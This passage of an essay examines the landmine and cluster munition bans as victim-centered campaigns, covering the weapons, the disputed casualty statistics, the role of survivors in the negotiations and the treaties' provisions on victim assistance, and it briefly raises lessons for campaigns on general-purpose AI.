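# The landmine and cluster munition bans as victim-centered campaigns, and what they can teach campaigns on general-purpose AI

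## What did the two treaties ban, and what is a victim-centered campaign?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlaw two kinds of explosive weapon that go on killing and injuring civilians long after the fighting has stopped. Both treaties came out of joint campaigns by non-governmental organizations (NGOs), people injured by the weapons, and a group of mostly small and middle-sized states. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty. Most other states joined the mine ban. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* puts the treaty's membership at 166 before five of Russia's neighbors began to leave it in December 2025.

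### How the weapons work

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. A typical one is 7 to 16 centimeters across and 5 to 10 centimeters high, and the simplest models cost as little as three US dollars, according to *Anti-personnel landmines*, a chapter of Nonproliferation eLearning's online course in arms control. Armies lay mines to protect a position, to keep the enemy from disarming nearby anti-tank mines, or to slow enemy troops and steer them into a place where they will come under fire.

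A landmine explodes when something presses down on it or pulls a wire. *Landmines*, a guide from the campaigners' own research project, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, describes the injuries. A blast mine wrecks the foot and leg of whoever steps on it, and infection then usually leads to amputation. A fragmentation mine throws out hundreds of pieces of metal that cause deep wounds, and one type springs about a meter into the air before it explodes, which widens its reach.

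The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition rests on the fact that nobody chooses when such a mine explodes or whom it hits. The ban does not apply to a charge that a soldier watching a road fires by remote control, or to anti-vehicle mines, which normally need far more weight to go off. It does apply to a homemade device that a footstep can trigger, whoever built it.

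A mine laid for one night's defense can stay live for decades after the fighting ends. By then the people crossing the ground are farmers, returning refugees and children. Jody Williams, the American activist who coordinated the campaign against mines, used to give the example of a grandmother collecting firewood to cook the family meal. *Measured in decades*, an article by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), estimates that mines killed or injured 15,000 to 20,000 people each year before the ban, while Nonproliferation eLearning puts the annual figure for the 1990s at around 26,000.

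A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Aircraft, artillery and missiles can all deliver it. According to ICRC's *Cluster munitions* (2010), a container holds from several dozen to more than 600 submunitions, which can cover up to tens of thousands of square meters. Many of the models in today's stockpiles were designed during the Cold War for use against tank and infantry formations. Most submunitions are unguided, and most are designed to explode on impact, but many fail to. Credible estimates from recent wars put the failure rate between 10 and 40 percent, so a container of 600 could leave 60 to 240 unexploded submunitions on the ground.

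A dud submunition acts much like a mine, exploding when somebody touches it (Human Rights Watch, 2008). In Laos, submunitions left over from the Vietnam War killed or injured 47 people between 2021 and 2023, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*.

A mine that lies in the ground for decades is working as intended, but a submunition that does so has malfunctioned, and some governments hoped to keep their newer cluster munitions by arguing that these failed less often. Cluster munitions also injure civilians during the attack itself. *Towards peace through legal innovation* (Corsi, 2009) notes that the submunitions from one weapon often cover an area the size of a football field, so even a strike on a military target can reach the houses next to it.

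### The principle of distinction and the 1980 convention

Both bans build on the principle of distinction, an older rule in the law of war. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (ICRC 2017). It follows that indiscriminate attacks are prohibited, including those with weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. A soldier who lays a mine may intend it for an enemy patrol but cannot control who sets it off. Corsi argues that cluster munitions violate this rule in two ways, first by spreading across a populated area and then by leaving duds behind.

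States wrote the principle into the preambles of both treaties. The principle alone had not ended the use of either weapon, because it applies to each attack separately. An army could always argue that a fenced minefield, or a cluster strike on tanks in open desert, put no civilian at risk, and Nonproliferation eLearning describes some uses of cluster munitions as arguably lawful. The United States and Russia held that armies needed to follow the existing rules better and that new ones were unnecessary. A total ban removes the argument over the circumstances of each attack.

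Before the bans, in 1980, states adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the CCW applies the general rules against indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering to particular weapons. It now consists of a framework agreement and five protocols, each on a different type of weapon or hazard. Some of the protocols are strict. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon.

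The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines restricted their use but did not ban it. In May 1996 states strengthened the protocol by requiring that mines be detectable and that any mine outside a marked and fenced area destroy or deactivate itself after a time. They did not agree on a ban, and UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* gives that failure as the reason for the Mine Ban Treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. Its 2003 protocol dealt with clearing up unexploded weapons after a war but, as the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) records, left governments free to go on developing and using cluster munitions.

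### What the treaties require

The two treaties open with nearly the same article. A state that joins promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire or stockpile the weapon, transfer it to anyone, or help others do any of this. It may keep a small number for purposes such as training people to find and clear them. The definition in the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) excludes a narrow class of weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.

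Austria's first draft of the mine treaty prohibited the use of mines on the ground that they were excessively injurious and indiscriminate in their effects. Some governments disliked the implication that states had been breaking international law all along. According to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by members of the ICRC's delegation, the next draft kept the ban but dropped the reason, so a state could sign without passing judgment on its own past wars.

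Each treaty also sets deadlines.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stockpiles | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
| Extension for stockpiles | None | Up to 4 years, and more in exceptional circumstances |
| Clear contaminated land | Within 10 years | Within 10 years |
| Extension for clearance | Up to 10 years, renewable | Up to 5 years, renewable |
| In force since | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |

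Each state's deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect for that state, so a late joiner gets the full period. If a later war leaves new cluster munition remnants on a member's land, the ten years for clearing them run from the end of active hostilities. A state that needs longer must apply to the other members, who decide by majority vote. Austria's first draft of the mine treaty set much shorter deadlines, with one year for destroying stockpiles and five for clearance. Both treaties also provide for help to the injured, and the 2008 text does so in much firmer terms.

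### Who campaigned, and when

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. It never had a central office, and by 1999 it had grown to more than 1,200 organizations in 80 countries (Williams 1999, *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*). The Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), which Human Rights Watch helped set up in November 2003, played the same role for cluster munitions.

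The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organization that has long helped develop the law of war. Its medical staff treated mine injuries in the field, and defense ministries that were suspicious of NGOs would listen to it. Canada began the Ottawa Process, which produced the mine ban through fast negotiations outside the usual UN forums. Norway hosted the last round of those talks and a decade later launched the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munition ban in the same way.

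The main dates are these:

- **10 October 1980:** States adopted the CCW, with a protocol that restricted mines.
- **October 1992:** The six NGOs founded the ICBL.
- **February 1994:** The ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called for a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines.
- **3 May 1996:** The CCW review conference ended without a ban, and Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa.
- **5 October 1996:** In Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997.
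- **18 September 1997:** A conference in Oslo adopted the Mine Ban Treaty.
- **3–4 December 1997:** In Ottawa, 122 states signed it.
- **17 November 2006:** Another CCW review conference closed with no mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, and Norway announced a separate process.
- **23 February 2007:** In Oslo, 46 states committed themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008.
- **30 May 2008:** In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.
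- **3–4 December 2008:** In Oslo, 94 states signed it.

The figure of 122 comes from UNODA (2019), in a collection of essays for the mine treaty's twentieth anniversary. Maslen and Herby count 121 governments at the ceremony.

### The three parts of a victim-centered campaign

A victim-centered campaign bases its case on identifiable people whom a weapon has injured. It has three parts, each of which can appear without the others.

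One part is evidence from medical reports, casualty counts and field surveys that establishes who is getting hurt, where and by what. Williams recalls in her foreword to the UNODA collection that ICRC medical staff had been reporting mine injuries for years before the ICRC called for a ban. Another part is images of the injured. The historian John English writes in the same volume that NGOs used highly evocative pictures of victims, along with stories of individual suffering, to focus public attention on mines.

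Injured survivors also address the public in their own words and argue with diplomats over what a treaty should contain. Williams ranks survivors among the ICBL's most powerful advocates. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History* credits survivors' presence and "vocal participation" throughout the process with helping to produce an agreement in record time. Both accounts come from sources with a stake in the story, and neither measures how much survivors influenced the outcome.

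The landmine and cluster munition campaigns used casualty figures, images of victims, and survivors' own testimony all at once, but these can be used separately. A hospital can publish its amputation figures without a photograph, and a charity can print a child's photograph without ever letting the child speak. They also work on different audiences. A casualty survey may persuade a defense ministry that a poster would not.

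The end of the Cold War also gave smaller states more room to act without the great powers. Williams herself attributes much of the cooperation between campaigners and governments to face-to-face meetings. English judges that legal argument counted for more than emotional appeals in the Geneva disarmament debates. It is therefore an open question which of the three parts produced the campaigns' results, and how much would have happened without them. The answer also matters for campaigns against dangers that have not yet injured anyone, including the gravest harms that critics predict from general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products).

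## How did campaigners make the injuries visible?

Hardly anyone had counted mine injuries among civilians before the 1990s. Military surgeons either left mines out of their papers or treated the wounds as ordinary combat injuries. Coupland and Russbach (1994), two ICRC doctors, suggested in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* that this had delayed recognition of the problem. Two publications began to document the injuries in late 1991, one by human rights investigators in Cambodia and the other by surgeons from the ICRC's field hospitals.

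### The first counts

In the spring of 1991, Asia Watch (a division of Human Rights Watch) and Physicians for Human Rights sent a team to Cambodia for six weeks. James Cobey, an orthopedic surgeon and epidemiologist on the team, later described its method in *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, a Physicians for Human Rights interview for the twentieth anniversary of the campaign's Nobel Prize. He recalled that a colleague wanted testimony, "but I wanted the numbers". The team counted the mine injuries in about two years of surgical logbooks from government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, then extrapolated to the whole country using estimates of its population and number of hospitals. It estimated that one in 236 Cambodians had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital.

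That ratio is probably a count of amputees. Cambodia had about 8.5 million people, and one in 236 of them makes 36,000, close to the 35,000 amputees that Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work* gives as the team's finding. It may also have been too high. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, cites a study from 1998 and 1999 that found 24,000 Cambodians who had survived a mine injury of any kind, and more than 14,000 who had died. Some of the amputees of 1991 will have died in between, so the gap doesn't prove an error, but one would expect the later figure to be the larger. (Kenneth Rutherford is a political scientist who lost both legs to a mine in Somalia in 1993. He took part in the campaign himself, and is also one of the sharper critics of its statistics.)

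The trip led to Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991), which documented how every warring faction in Cambodia used mines, concluded that the CCW's mine protocol had failed to protect civilians, and called for a comprehensive ban. According to Rutherford, the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children had already called for a ban in testimony to the US Senate that January. In 1993 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*, which called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion". It combined seven country studies with research on who made and exported mines, based partly on US government documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

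The ICRC's surgeons had the narrower purpose of telling other surgeons what to expect. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, Coupland and Korver (1991) reviewed one year's records of 757 mine patients at two hospitals and sorted the injuries into three patterns. The 201 patients who had stepped on a buried mine fared worst. They lost 210 feet or legs and went to the operating theater 4.6 times on average, and three-quarters of them needed blood. The 369 patients hit by fragments from a mine nearby lost 22 feet or legs, and only 14 percent needed blood. Another 41 patients, eight of them children, had been handling a mine when it exploded, and most lost part or all of a hand.

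This was evidence the campaign could not have produced itself. It appeared in the *British Medical Journal* and established that buried mines cause a recognizable injury that is unusually costly to treat. A much later medical article, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls this clinical description an important basis of the campaign for a ban. Coupland and Korver did not name the two hospitals or even their countries, because doing so would have breached the ICRC's neutrality.

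Hospital records leave out victims who never reach a hospital. Most of the 757 patients had traveled for six hours or more, and only six died after admission, which suggests that the most severely injured had died on the way. By 1994 Coupland and Russbach had data on 3,264 mine patients from the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Of these patients, 39 percent had lost one leg and 3 percent had lost both. Coupland and Russbach estimated that ICRC hospitals saw fewer than one in ten of Afghanistan's mine victims.

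In March 1994, a medical team from Physicians for Human Rights went from household to household in two areas of Mozambique, asking about deaths and injuries to count casualties missing from hospital data. *Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique* reports 8 casualties per thousand living people in one area and almost 17 in the other, several times more than hospital data had suggested. Nearly half of the victims had died.

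### From the ward to the front page

Newspapers picked up the field reports quickly. In June 1992 the Los Angeles Times (1992) cited the Cambodia report's figure that at least 6,000 people had lost limbs to mines in 1990 alone, and almost as many had bled to death. The following April, a dispatch in the Los Angeles Times (1993) began with Yourse Pisei, who was 25 and walking to market when an explosion knocked her over and she saw that her foot was gone. After her story, the dispatch reported that mines had disabled 36,000 Cambodians and that there were 200 new amputees a month.

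An amputation is easy to photograph. Viewers understand it without a caption, and it stays visible for life, so a photographer could take the picture years after the explosion, in a limb workshop far from any minefield. But a photograph can't show how the rest of the person's life goes, and the ICRC tried to show that too. *Assistance for Victims of Anti-Personnel Mines*, a 1997 booklet by Coupland, used hospital data and testimony to sketch three typical victims. A rice farmer of 32 picks up a dark green object in the mud and loses a hand and the sight of one eye. Her husband cannot feed her and the children on one income, so he sends her back to her mother, who tells her to beg. A boy of ten steps on a mine while hunting for scrap shells to sell and needs three artificial legs in eighteen months. A soldier dies of fragment wounds in a hospital with no surgeon.

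Rutherford argues that the statistics got the problem noticed and the stories made people grasp it. The ICBL and the ICRC featured victims in their educational and fundraising material and sponsored survivors to take part in international conferences. Canadian ministers then talked about victims in their speeches. Rutherford calls this perhaps the most important reason the issue drew so much political attention so fast.

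Mike Croll, who opposed the ban, came to much the same conclusion, which supports a view that might count for little from a campaigner alone. In *The History of Landmines* (1998), which Rutherford quotes at length, Croll complained of "powerful images of dreadfully wounded civilians" and thought that they exaggerated the scale of the problem. But he credited those images with galvanizing public opinion and prompting several countries to restrict mines on their own.

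In November 1995 the ICRC started a public advertising campaign under the slogan "Landmines must be stopped". This was a sharp change for an organization that prefers confidential talks with governments, and whose surgeons four years earlier would not say which country they were working in. Handicap International, one of the ICBL's founders, used a symbol instead of a photograph. In August 1997 it put up Swiss artist Daniel Berset's *Broken Chair*, a wooden chair 12 meters high with one leg blown to splinters, opposite the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The group meant it to stay for three months, until the treaty signing, but it became a landmark of the city.

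The best-known pictures of the campaign are of Diana, Princess of Wales. In January 1997 she went to Angola with the British Red Cross, met amputees, and walked in a visor and body armor along a cleared lane through a minefield. A junior defense minister in London called her a loose cannon, which turned a charity visit into a political story. In August she visited survivors in Bosnia with Rutherford and a fellow survivor, Jerry White. She died on 31 August, the day before the final treaty negotiations opened in Oslo.

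It is hard to show that Diana changed any government's mind. Belgium had passed the first national ban in March 1995, and in October 1996 Canada had challenged governments to sign a treaty, so the process was well under way before she visited Angola. Britain gave up its mines in May 1997, but its Labour government had just won an election with a ban in its manifesto. The United States attended the Oslo conference and refused to sign. Her visits probably did more to get the public talking about mines than to win votes at the conference.

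There is better evidence that press coverage as a whole put governments on the defensive. After Oslo the US defense secretary, William Cohen, wrote that news reports could easily leave the impression that his country was largely responsible for the tragedy, an impression he called "simply wrong". Rutherford also describes how the Clinton administration responded to public pressure by relabeling the anti-personnel mines that the army packaged with anti-tank mines. Officials now called them submunitions or anti-handling devices because publicity had made the word "mine" embarrassing, but the army still wanted to keep them.

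### How many mines, and how many casualties?

The campaign's most quoted number was an estimate of the mines in the ground, usually 100 million or more. An early source was a symposium that the ICRC held in Montreux in April 1993 for 60 officers, diplomats, doctors and clearance experts. Coupland and Russbach report its estimate as 100 to 200 million active mines in at least 27 countries. Rutherford traces the upper figure to a paper that Patrick Blagden, a UN demining expert, presented there. In 1994 the US State Department put the total at 80 to 110 million, and in 1998 it lowered this to between 59 and 69 million. The drop reflected revised guesses rather than mine clearance.

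The national figures behind the total were even less reliable. The estimate for Afghanistan started at 35 million mines and was later cut to 10 million, which Croll called a conveniently round figure. He calculated that even to reach 10 million, Soviet forces would have had to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. In 1998 the State Department estimated 5 to 7 million. A Red Cross deminer said the number claimed for Angola would have required four jumbo jets full of mines to land every day for 20 years. Early reports put the number of mines Iraq laid around the 1991 Gulf War at 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million.

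Rutherford concludes that many NGO statistics were inflated and that journalists and officials repeated them without checking. The figures drew serious questions only in the last months before the signing, when the issue was already too prominent for those questions to matter. Some figures continued to circulate after the ICBL had dropped them. In September 1999, for example, CNN told its viewers that armies were laying more than 40,000 mines a week, which had no factual basis.

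The number of mines is a poor measure of harm because, as Coupland points out, a single mine, or even the suspicion of one, can close a road for weeks. The inflated totals made clearance look close to hopeless, but they were little help in estimating how many people were getting hurt.

Campaigners made the injuries visible with a famous figure of 26,000 people killed or injured by mines each year, about 80 percent of them civilians. The figure did not come from a census, and people repeated it carelessly. Rutherford himself writes on one page that mines kill more than 24,000 people a year, and on another that they kill and maim more than 26,000.

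The ICRC's registry of mine incidents, which Coupland describes, allows a rough check. It listed 9,384 casualties in more than 40 countries between January 1995 and November 1996, or about 4,900 a year, and Coupland was certain that these were only a small minority of the real total. If the figure of 26,000 was right, the registry included roughly one casualty in five. If the ICRC's present estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 is right, it included between a quarter and a third. Both are plausible, so the casualty figure was probably too high by a third or more but of the right order of magnitude, whereas the mine counts for some countries were several times too large.

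Subtracting today's casualty figures from the 1990s estimates does not give the number of lives saved. The ICRC figure of at least 6,279 casualties for 2024 counts only recorded cases and includes those caused by other explosive remnants of war, while the 1990s estimates were meant to include unrecorded cases too.

### Were civilians the likeliest victims?

The political scientists De Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander (1998) made a more searching criticism in *(Re)presenting landmines from protector to enemy*. They argued that the campaign succeeded by changing the meaning of the landmine from a legitimate weapon with which a state protects its people to a scourge against humanity. In their view, it did this partly by presenting civilians as the most likely victims, despite data to the contrary. They also thought that making the mine itself the enemy let governments join the fight against it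 without answering for having made and laid mines.

Much of the contrary data came from the ICRC. Women, children and older men made up about 13 percent of the mine patients in one of Coupland and Korver's hospitals, 30 percent in the other, and 32 percent in the larger sample of 1994. In Coupland's 1997 booklet, 68.7 percent of mine patients were men between 15 and 50, a group the booklet labels potential combatants. Even in the incident registry, which was meant to record who was a civilian, only 3,999 of the 9,384 casualties are listed as civilians.

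Mines did not stand out from other weapons in the share of injured people who were civilians. *Effect of Conventional Weapons on Civilian Injuries* (Coupland and Samnegaard, 1999) compared 18,877 patients from ICRC hospitals by the type of weapon that had injured them, using age and sex to identify civilians. Civilians made up 19 percent of those injured by bullets, 31 percent of those injured by mines (including anti-tank mines), and 34 percent of those injured by shells, bombs and mortars, though nobody was proposing to ban artillery. In besieged Kabul, the civilian share was higher for all three groups, and it was again higher for shells and bombs than for mines.

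The campaigners can fairly reply that the surgeons classed every man of fighting age as a possible combatant, without asking whether he was a fighter. A farmer of 30 who stepped on a mine in his own field was counted with the soldiers. Coupland and Samnegaard therefore thought the true civilian share "almost certainly higher" than their figures. Coupland also cites a study from Cambodia in which only 27 percent of the men injured by mines had been engaged in military activity. If that held for the men of fighting age in the ICRC's hospitals, about 81 percent of all the mine patients would have been civilians, almost exactly what the campaign claimed. This calculation applies a figure from one country to hospitals in several others, so it shows only that the claim was possible.

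The civilian share of mine victims depends even more on when they are counted. ICRC war hospitals operate during wars, when soldiers are the people most likely to walk through minefields. When refugees began returning to Afghanistan in 1992, mine patients at the ICRC's hospitals in Pakistan doubled from 50 to 100 a month. The share of women among them rose from 2 to 6 percent and the share of children from 14 to 25 percent. In Georgia, civilians were 80 percent of mine victims in 1994 and 1995. A similar shift came much later in Colombia. According to *The Story They Tell*, soldiers and police have been 59.5 percent of the country's victims since 1990, but civilians have been about 60 percent of each year's victims since 2019.

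The strongest support arrived long after the treaty. For University of Queensland's *Civilians face increasing harm from deadly explosive weapons* (2026), Stacey Pizzino pooled records of 105,931 casualties of mines and other explosive ordnance from 17 countries and regions, and found that almost 90 percent were civilians. These records include homemade bombs and other munitions, so they do not settle what anti-personnel mines were doing in 1993. The counts compare as follows:

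| Source | People counted | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupland and Korver | 757 patients in two ICRC hospitals | 13% and 30%, by age and sex |
| Coupland and Russbach | 3,264 ICRC patients | 32%, by age and sex |
| Coupland and Samnegaard | 4,686 ICRC patients, 1991–1998 | 31%, by age and sex |
| Coupland | 9,384 casualties in the ICRC registry, 1995–1996 | 43% |
| *Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique* | Victims found in a household survey, 1994 | 68% |
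| University of Queensland | 105,931 casualties of mines and other ordnance | Almost 90% |

On balance, the critics were right that the campaign claimed more than the hospital data of its time could support. But the campaigners were probably right that most of the people a minefield injures over its whole life, including the decades after the soldiers have gone home, are civilians. This harm over decades distinguishes mines from artillery far better than the share of civilians in a wartime hospital ward does.

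### Counting cluster munition casualties

The campaign against cluster munitions needed its own casualty figures, but no global count existed until 2006. Hospitals and clearance teams often recorded submunitions together with other unexploded ordnance. To separate them, Handicap International collected existing records and field data from affected countries and counted only casualties it could confirm were caused by cluster munitions. *Fatal Footprint*, its preliminary report of November 2006, listed 11,044 confirmed casualties, 98 percent of them civilians. The fuller *Circle of Impact* of May 2007 raised the count to 13,306.

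Handicap International separated these confirmed cases from its estimate of the real total, which was at least 55,000 and possibly as high as 100,000. In this it was more careful than the mine campaign had been. The gap between the two figures reflects how many casualties went unrecorded. Several heavily bombed countries had no working system for recording casualties, and records were especially incomplete for people hurt during the strikes rather than afterward by duds.

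The 98 percent figure is uncertain for a similar reason. Armies seldom publish their losses by weapon, so soldiers hit during an attack are the casualties least likely to be counted. A complete record would probably show a lower civilian share. It would also show many more civilian casualties. Governments that wanted to keep the weapon had no competing count.

Television had already covered cluster munitions by the time *Fatal Footprint* appeared, because of a war in Lebanon. In July and August 2006, Israel fought Hezbollah there for 34 days and fired an estimated four million submunitions into the south of the country, most of them in the last three days, when a ceasefire was in sight. UN clearance staff thought up to a million had failed to explode. Families who returned home as soon as the fighting stopped found these duds in gardens, olive groves and bedrooms, and over the next year and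 a half the duds killed or injured about 200 civilians. Jan Egeland, the UN's humanitarian chief, called the strikes in the final days "completely immoral".

Laos had suffered far more over decades, but with little effect on diplomacy. In Lebanon the injuries came within days of the strikes, while foreign reporters and UN staff were still there, and everyone knew who had fired the weapons. Norway announced its separate treaty process three months after the ceasefire. The war was not the only cause, since the CMC had been at work since 2003 and Belgium's parliament had voted to outlaw cluster munitions in February 2006, five months before the fighting began.

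## What did survivors do in the negotiations, and what did they win?

Survivors lobbied governments for a ban on each weapon and for help for the people it had already injured. They had plenty of allies on the ban, but they first had to persuade their own side on assistance, because in 1997 some campaigners and governments were indifferent or opposed to including it in the landmine treaty. Ten years later, the negotiators of the cluster munition treaty treated assistance as essential from their first conference.

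### Cambodian survivors and the Landmine Survivors Network

Cambodian mine survivors joined the campaign in 1994 through the Jesuit Refugee Service, a Catholic organization that had worked in the refugee camps on the Thai border since the early 1980s. Valcárcel Silvela (2024), a member of its staff, tells the story in *Unorthodox and Historic*. When the refugees went home, the organization ran a training workshop in Cambodia, the Center of the Dove, for people from all four sides of the civil war. A sculpture teacher there once told a student that the student had probably laid the mine that took the teacher's right leg.

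Four former soldiers at the center wrote a letter saying they had once laid the mines that blew off one another's arms and legs. They begged the world to stop making and laying mines, to start clearing them, and to let disabled people live a full life. Sister Denise Coghlan, who leads the Jesuits' work in Cambodia, dates the country's movement against mines to this letter. Her organization committed to making sure injured people would "speak for themselves".

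One of the four, Tun Channareth, was a former soldier who had laid mines himself, although the campaign's case rested mainly on injured civilians. He asked the Pope to support a ban, and the Pope did. In 1997 he rolled his wheelchair onto a stage in Oslo to accept the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the ICBL. He was still lobbying diplomats in Geneva in November 2022.

Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford founded the Landmine Survivors Network in 1996 to get survivors a fair hearing inside the ICBL. According to *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (2022), Rutherford described how hard it was to get survivors treated as equals by allies who saw them as "poor victims" and "poster children" for the harm that mines do. The campaign used survivors' injuries to argue for a ban, but their demand for assistance had no secure place on its agenda.

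### How assistance entered the mine treaty

The draft treaty that governments discussed in Vienna in February 1997 contained no measures for survivors, and neither did the next two drafts, according to *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. An NGO conference in Mozambique called for assistance to survivors that February. The Landmine Survivors Network lobbied governments, held press conferences and staged stunts.

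The breakthrough came at a conference in Brussels in late June. When the draft discussed there again left survivors out, the network issued a strongly worded protest with Handicap International, Medico International and the Jesuit Refugee Service. By the end of the conference they had won over South Africa and the ICRC. South Africa was a useful ally because its ambassador, Jacob Selebi, went on to chair the final negotiations in Oslo.

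In Brussels, 97 states signed a declaration on the essential elements of the treaty. Valcárcel Silvela lists these as a comprehensive ban, the destruction of mines, and cooperation on clearance. The declaration still had nothing on the injured, so the duty to assist them must have entered the text in the twelve weeks between the declaration and the treaty's adoption on 18 September.

Article 6(3) of the treaty requires each state "in a position to do so" to help with the care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration of mine victims. No earlier multilateral arms control agreement had addressed the needs of a weapon's victims. But the qualifier applies to rich donors and mined countries alike, so any government can claim that it is not in a position to help, and the article gives no detail on what help should involve.

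Three drafts of the treaty lacked the clause, a known group of organizations objected, and the final text included it. This is good evidence that the protesters got the clause added, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the survivors and how much to the charities that protested with them.

At a 2004 review conference in Nairobi, the treaty's members filled in some of the missing detail with an action plan that was not legally binding. They added psychological care, called for data on victims, and encouraged governments to include survivors in their delegations.

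### The Ban Advocates

In Belgrade in September 2007, Handicap International's Belgian branch brought together a first group of people affected by cluster munitions. Project coordinator Stan Brabant introduced ten of them in an October post on the blog Disarmament Insight. They came from Afghanistan, Lebanon, Serbia and Tajikistan and called themselves the Ban Advocates. Some were relatives of the injured. Dusica Vučković, for example, joined with her husband, Sladjan. A submunition had severely injured him while he was clearing unexploded ones.

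Brabant and his colleagues spent two days listening to the survivors' stories, then trained them to talk to diplomats, soldiers and journalists. They wanted the survivors to influence the treaty, and Brabant expected them to bring some realism to theoretical discussions. The official launch was planned for just before the Vienna conference that December.

The Ban Advocates project got its first money from Norway, Germany and the CMC. Norway had started the treaty negotiations and wanted them to succeed. Its support doesn't make the Ban Advocates' testimony less true, but it gave them much easier access to the negotiations than the Landmine Survivors Network had had ten years before.

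*Implementing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Vignard, Brabant and colleagues, 2010) collects accounts by people who took part. Brabant describes the Ban Advocates' first major appearance, on 3 October 2007, at a conference in Belgrade for countries affected by cluster munitions. Sladjan Vučković told the delegates about a road he had cleared after NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, where he found a blue car full of holes, with a child's bag of toys on the back seat and a milk bottle underneath. Someone had already taken the family's bodies away.

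One delegate later told Ruth Mayne, who evaluated the project for its organizers, that most people in the room had felt like crying. The delegate was relieved that the next speaker, also a Ban Advocate, spoke about the practical side of victim assistance and gave everyone time to recover. The two kinds of speech seem to have worked well together, and the Ban Advocates kept using both.

Soraj Ghulam Habib, a 16-year-old from Afghanistan, spoke at the opening session of the Wellington conference in February 2008. A submunition had injured him so badly that doctors at first advised his father not to try to save him. He told the delegates that people laughed at him and took him for a beggar, and asked whether they still wanted to talk about exceptions, transition periods and "interoperability" (joint operations with allies that stay outside the treaty). Two days later Dejan Dikic, from Serbia,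 presented a list of practical requests, including a national plan with deadlines, a government office responsible for carrying it out, regular public reports, and a role for survivors in decisions.

When governments negotiated the final text in Dublin in May, the Ban Advocates had no right to speak in the formal talks on the prohibition. They spent much of their time meeting delegations that had doubts about a complete ban. Dikic told a press conference that he got furious when military experts promised to make the weapon humane and safe. Borrie (2008) recalls in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that many delegates turned to applaud the survivors in the room when the conference adopted the treaty on 30 May.

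### What each treaty promises victims

The two treaties share most of their basic structure, but their provisions on victims are far apart.

| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assist | Any member "in a position to do so" | Every member with victims in areas under its jurisdiction or control |
| Who is a victim | Not defined | People killed or harmed physically, psychologically, economically, socially or in their rights, and affected families and communities |
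| What assistance includes | Care, rehabilitation, social and economic reintegration | Medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, social and economic inclusion |
| How to provide it | No details | Needs assessment, data collection, laws, a plan with a budget and timetable, a responsible office |
| Role of victims | None | States must consult and involve them |
| Discrimination | No rule | None among victims, or between them and people disabled by other causes |
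| Reporting on assistance | Not required | Required |

The 2008 treaty defines "victim" broadly, since a person needs to have suffered only one of the harms it lists. A woman whose husband died when he picked up a submunition is a victim if she lost his income, even if she was miles away. The definition covers "all persons", so it also includes injured soldiers.

The rule against discrimination protects people the treaty does not cover. Negotiators, above all the ICRC's delegation, did not want a hospital to treat a cluster munition victim ahead of someone with the same injury from a mine. They then worried that a government could satisfy the rule by neglecting everyone equally, so they added that differences in treatment should depend on need.

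Markus Reiterer, the Austrian diplomat who led the talks on assistance, sets out the limits of Article 5 in his contribution to Vignard and colleagues. The article obliges governments to assist "adequately", which allows a poor country to do less. It creates a duty for states under international law but gives individuals no right to claim anything. It also puts the main burden on the country where the victims live.

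Negotiators had repeatedly asked whether the state that used the weapons should carry that burden instead. At the Belgrade conference, the affected countries accepted the burden in return for donors' promises of help. Those promises are in Article 6, which still includes the phrase "in a position to do so." Laos therefore has a binding duty toward tens of thousands of survivors, most of them injured by bombs the United States dropped. The United States has no such duty because it is outside the treaty. Dikic had asked in Dublin for the countries that use cluster munitions to take responsibility for victims, so the survivors got much less than they wanted on this point.

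The cluster munition convention's stronger text has had some influence on the mine treaty. The action plan that mine treaty members adopted in 2009 borrowed from it, and ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the 1997 treaty's duty to assist victims as extending to survivors' families and communities, which Article 6(3) of that treaty does not mention.

### Where Article 5 came from

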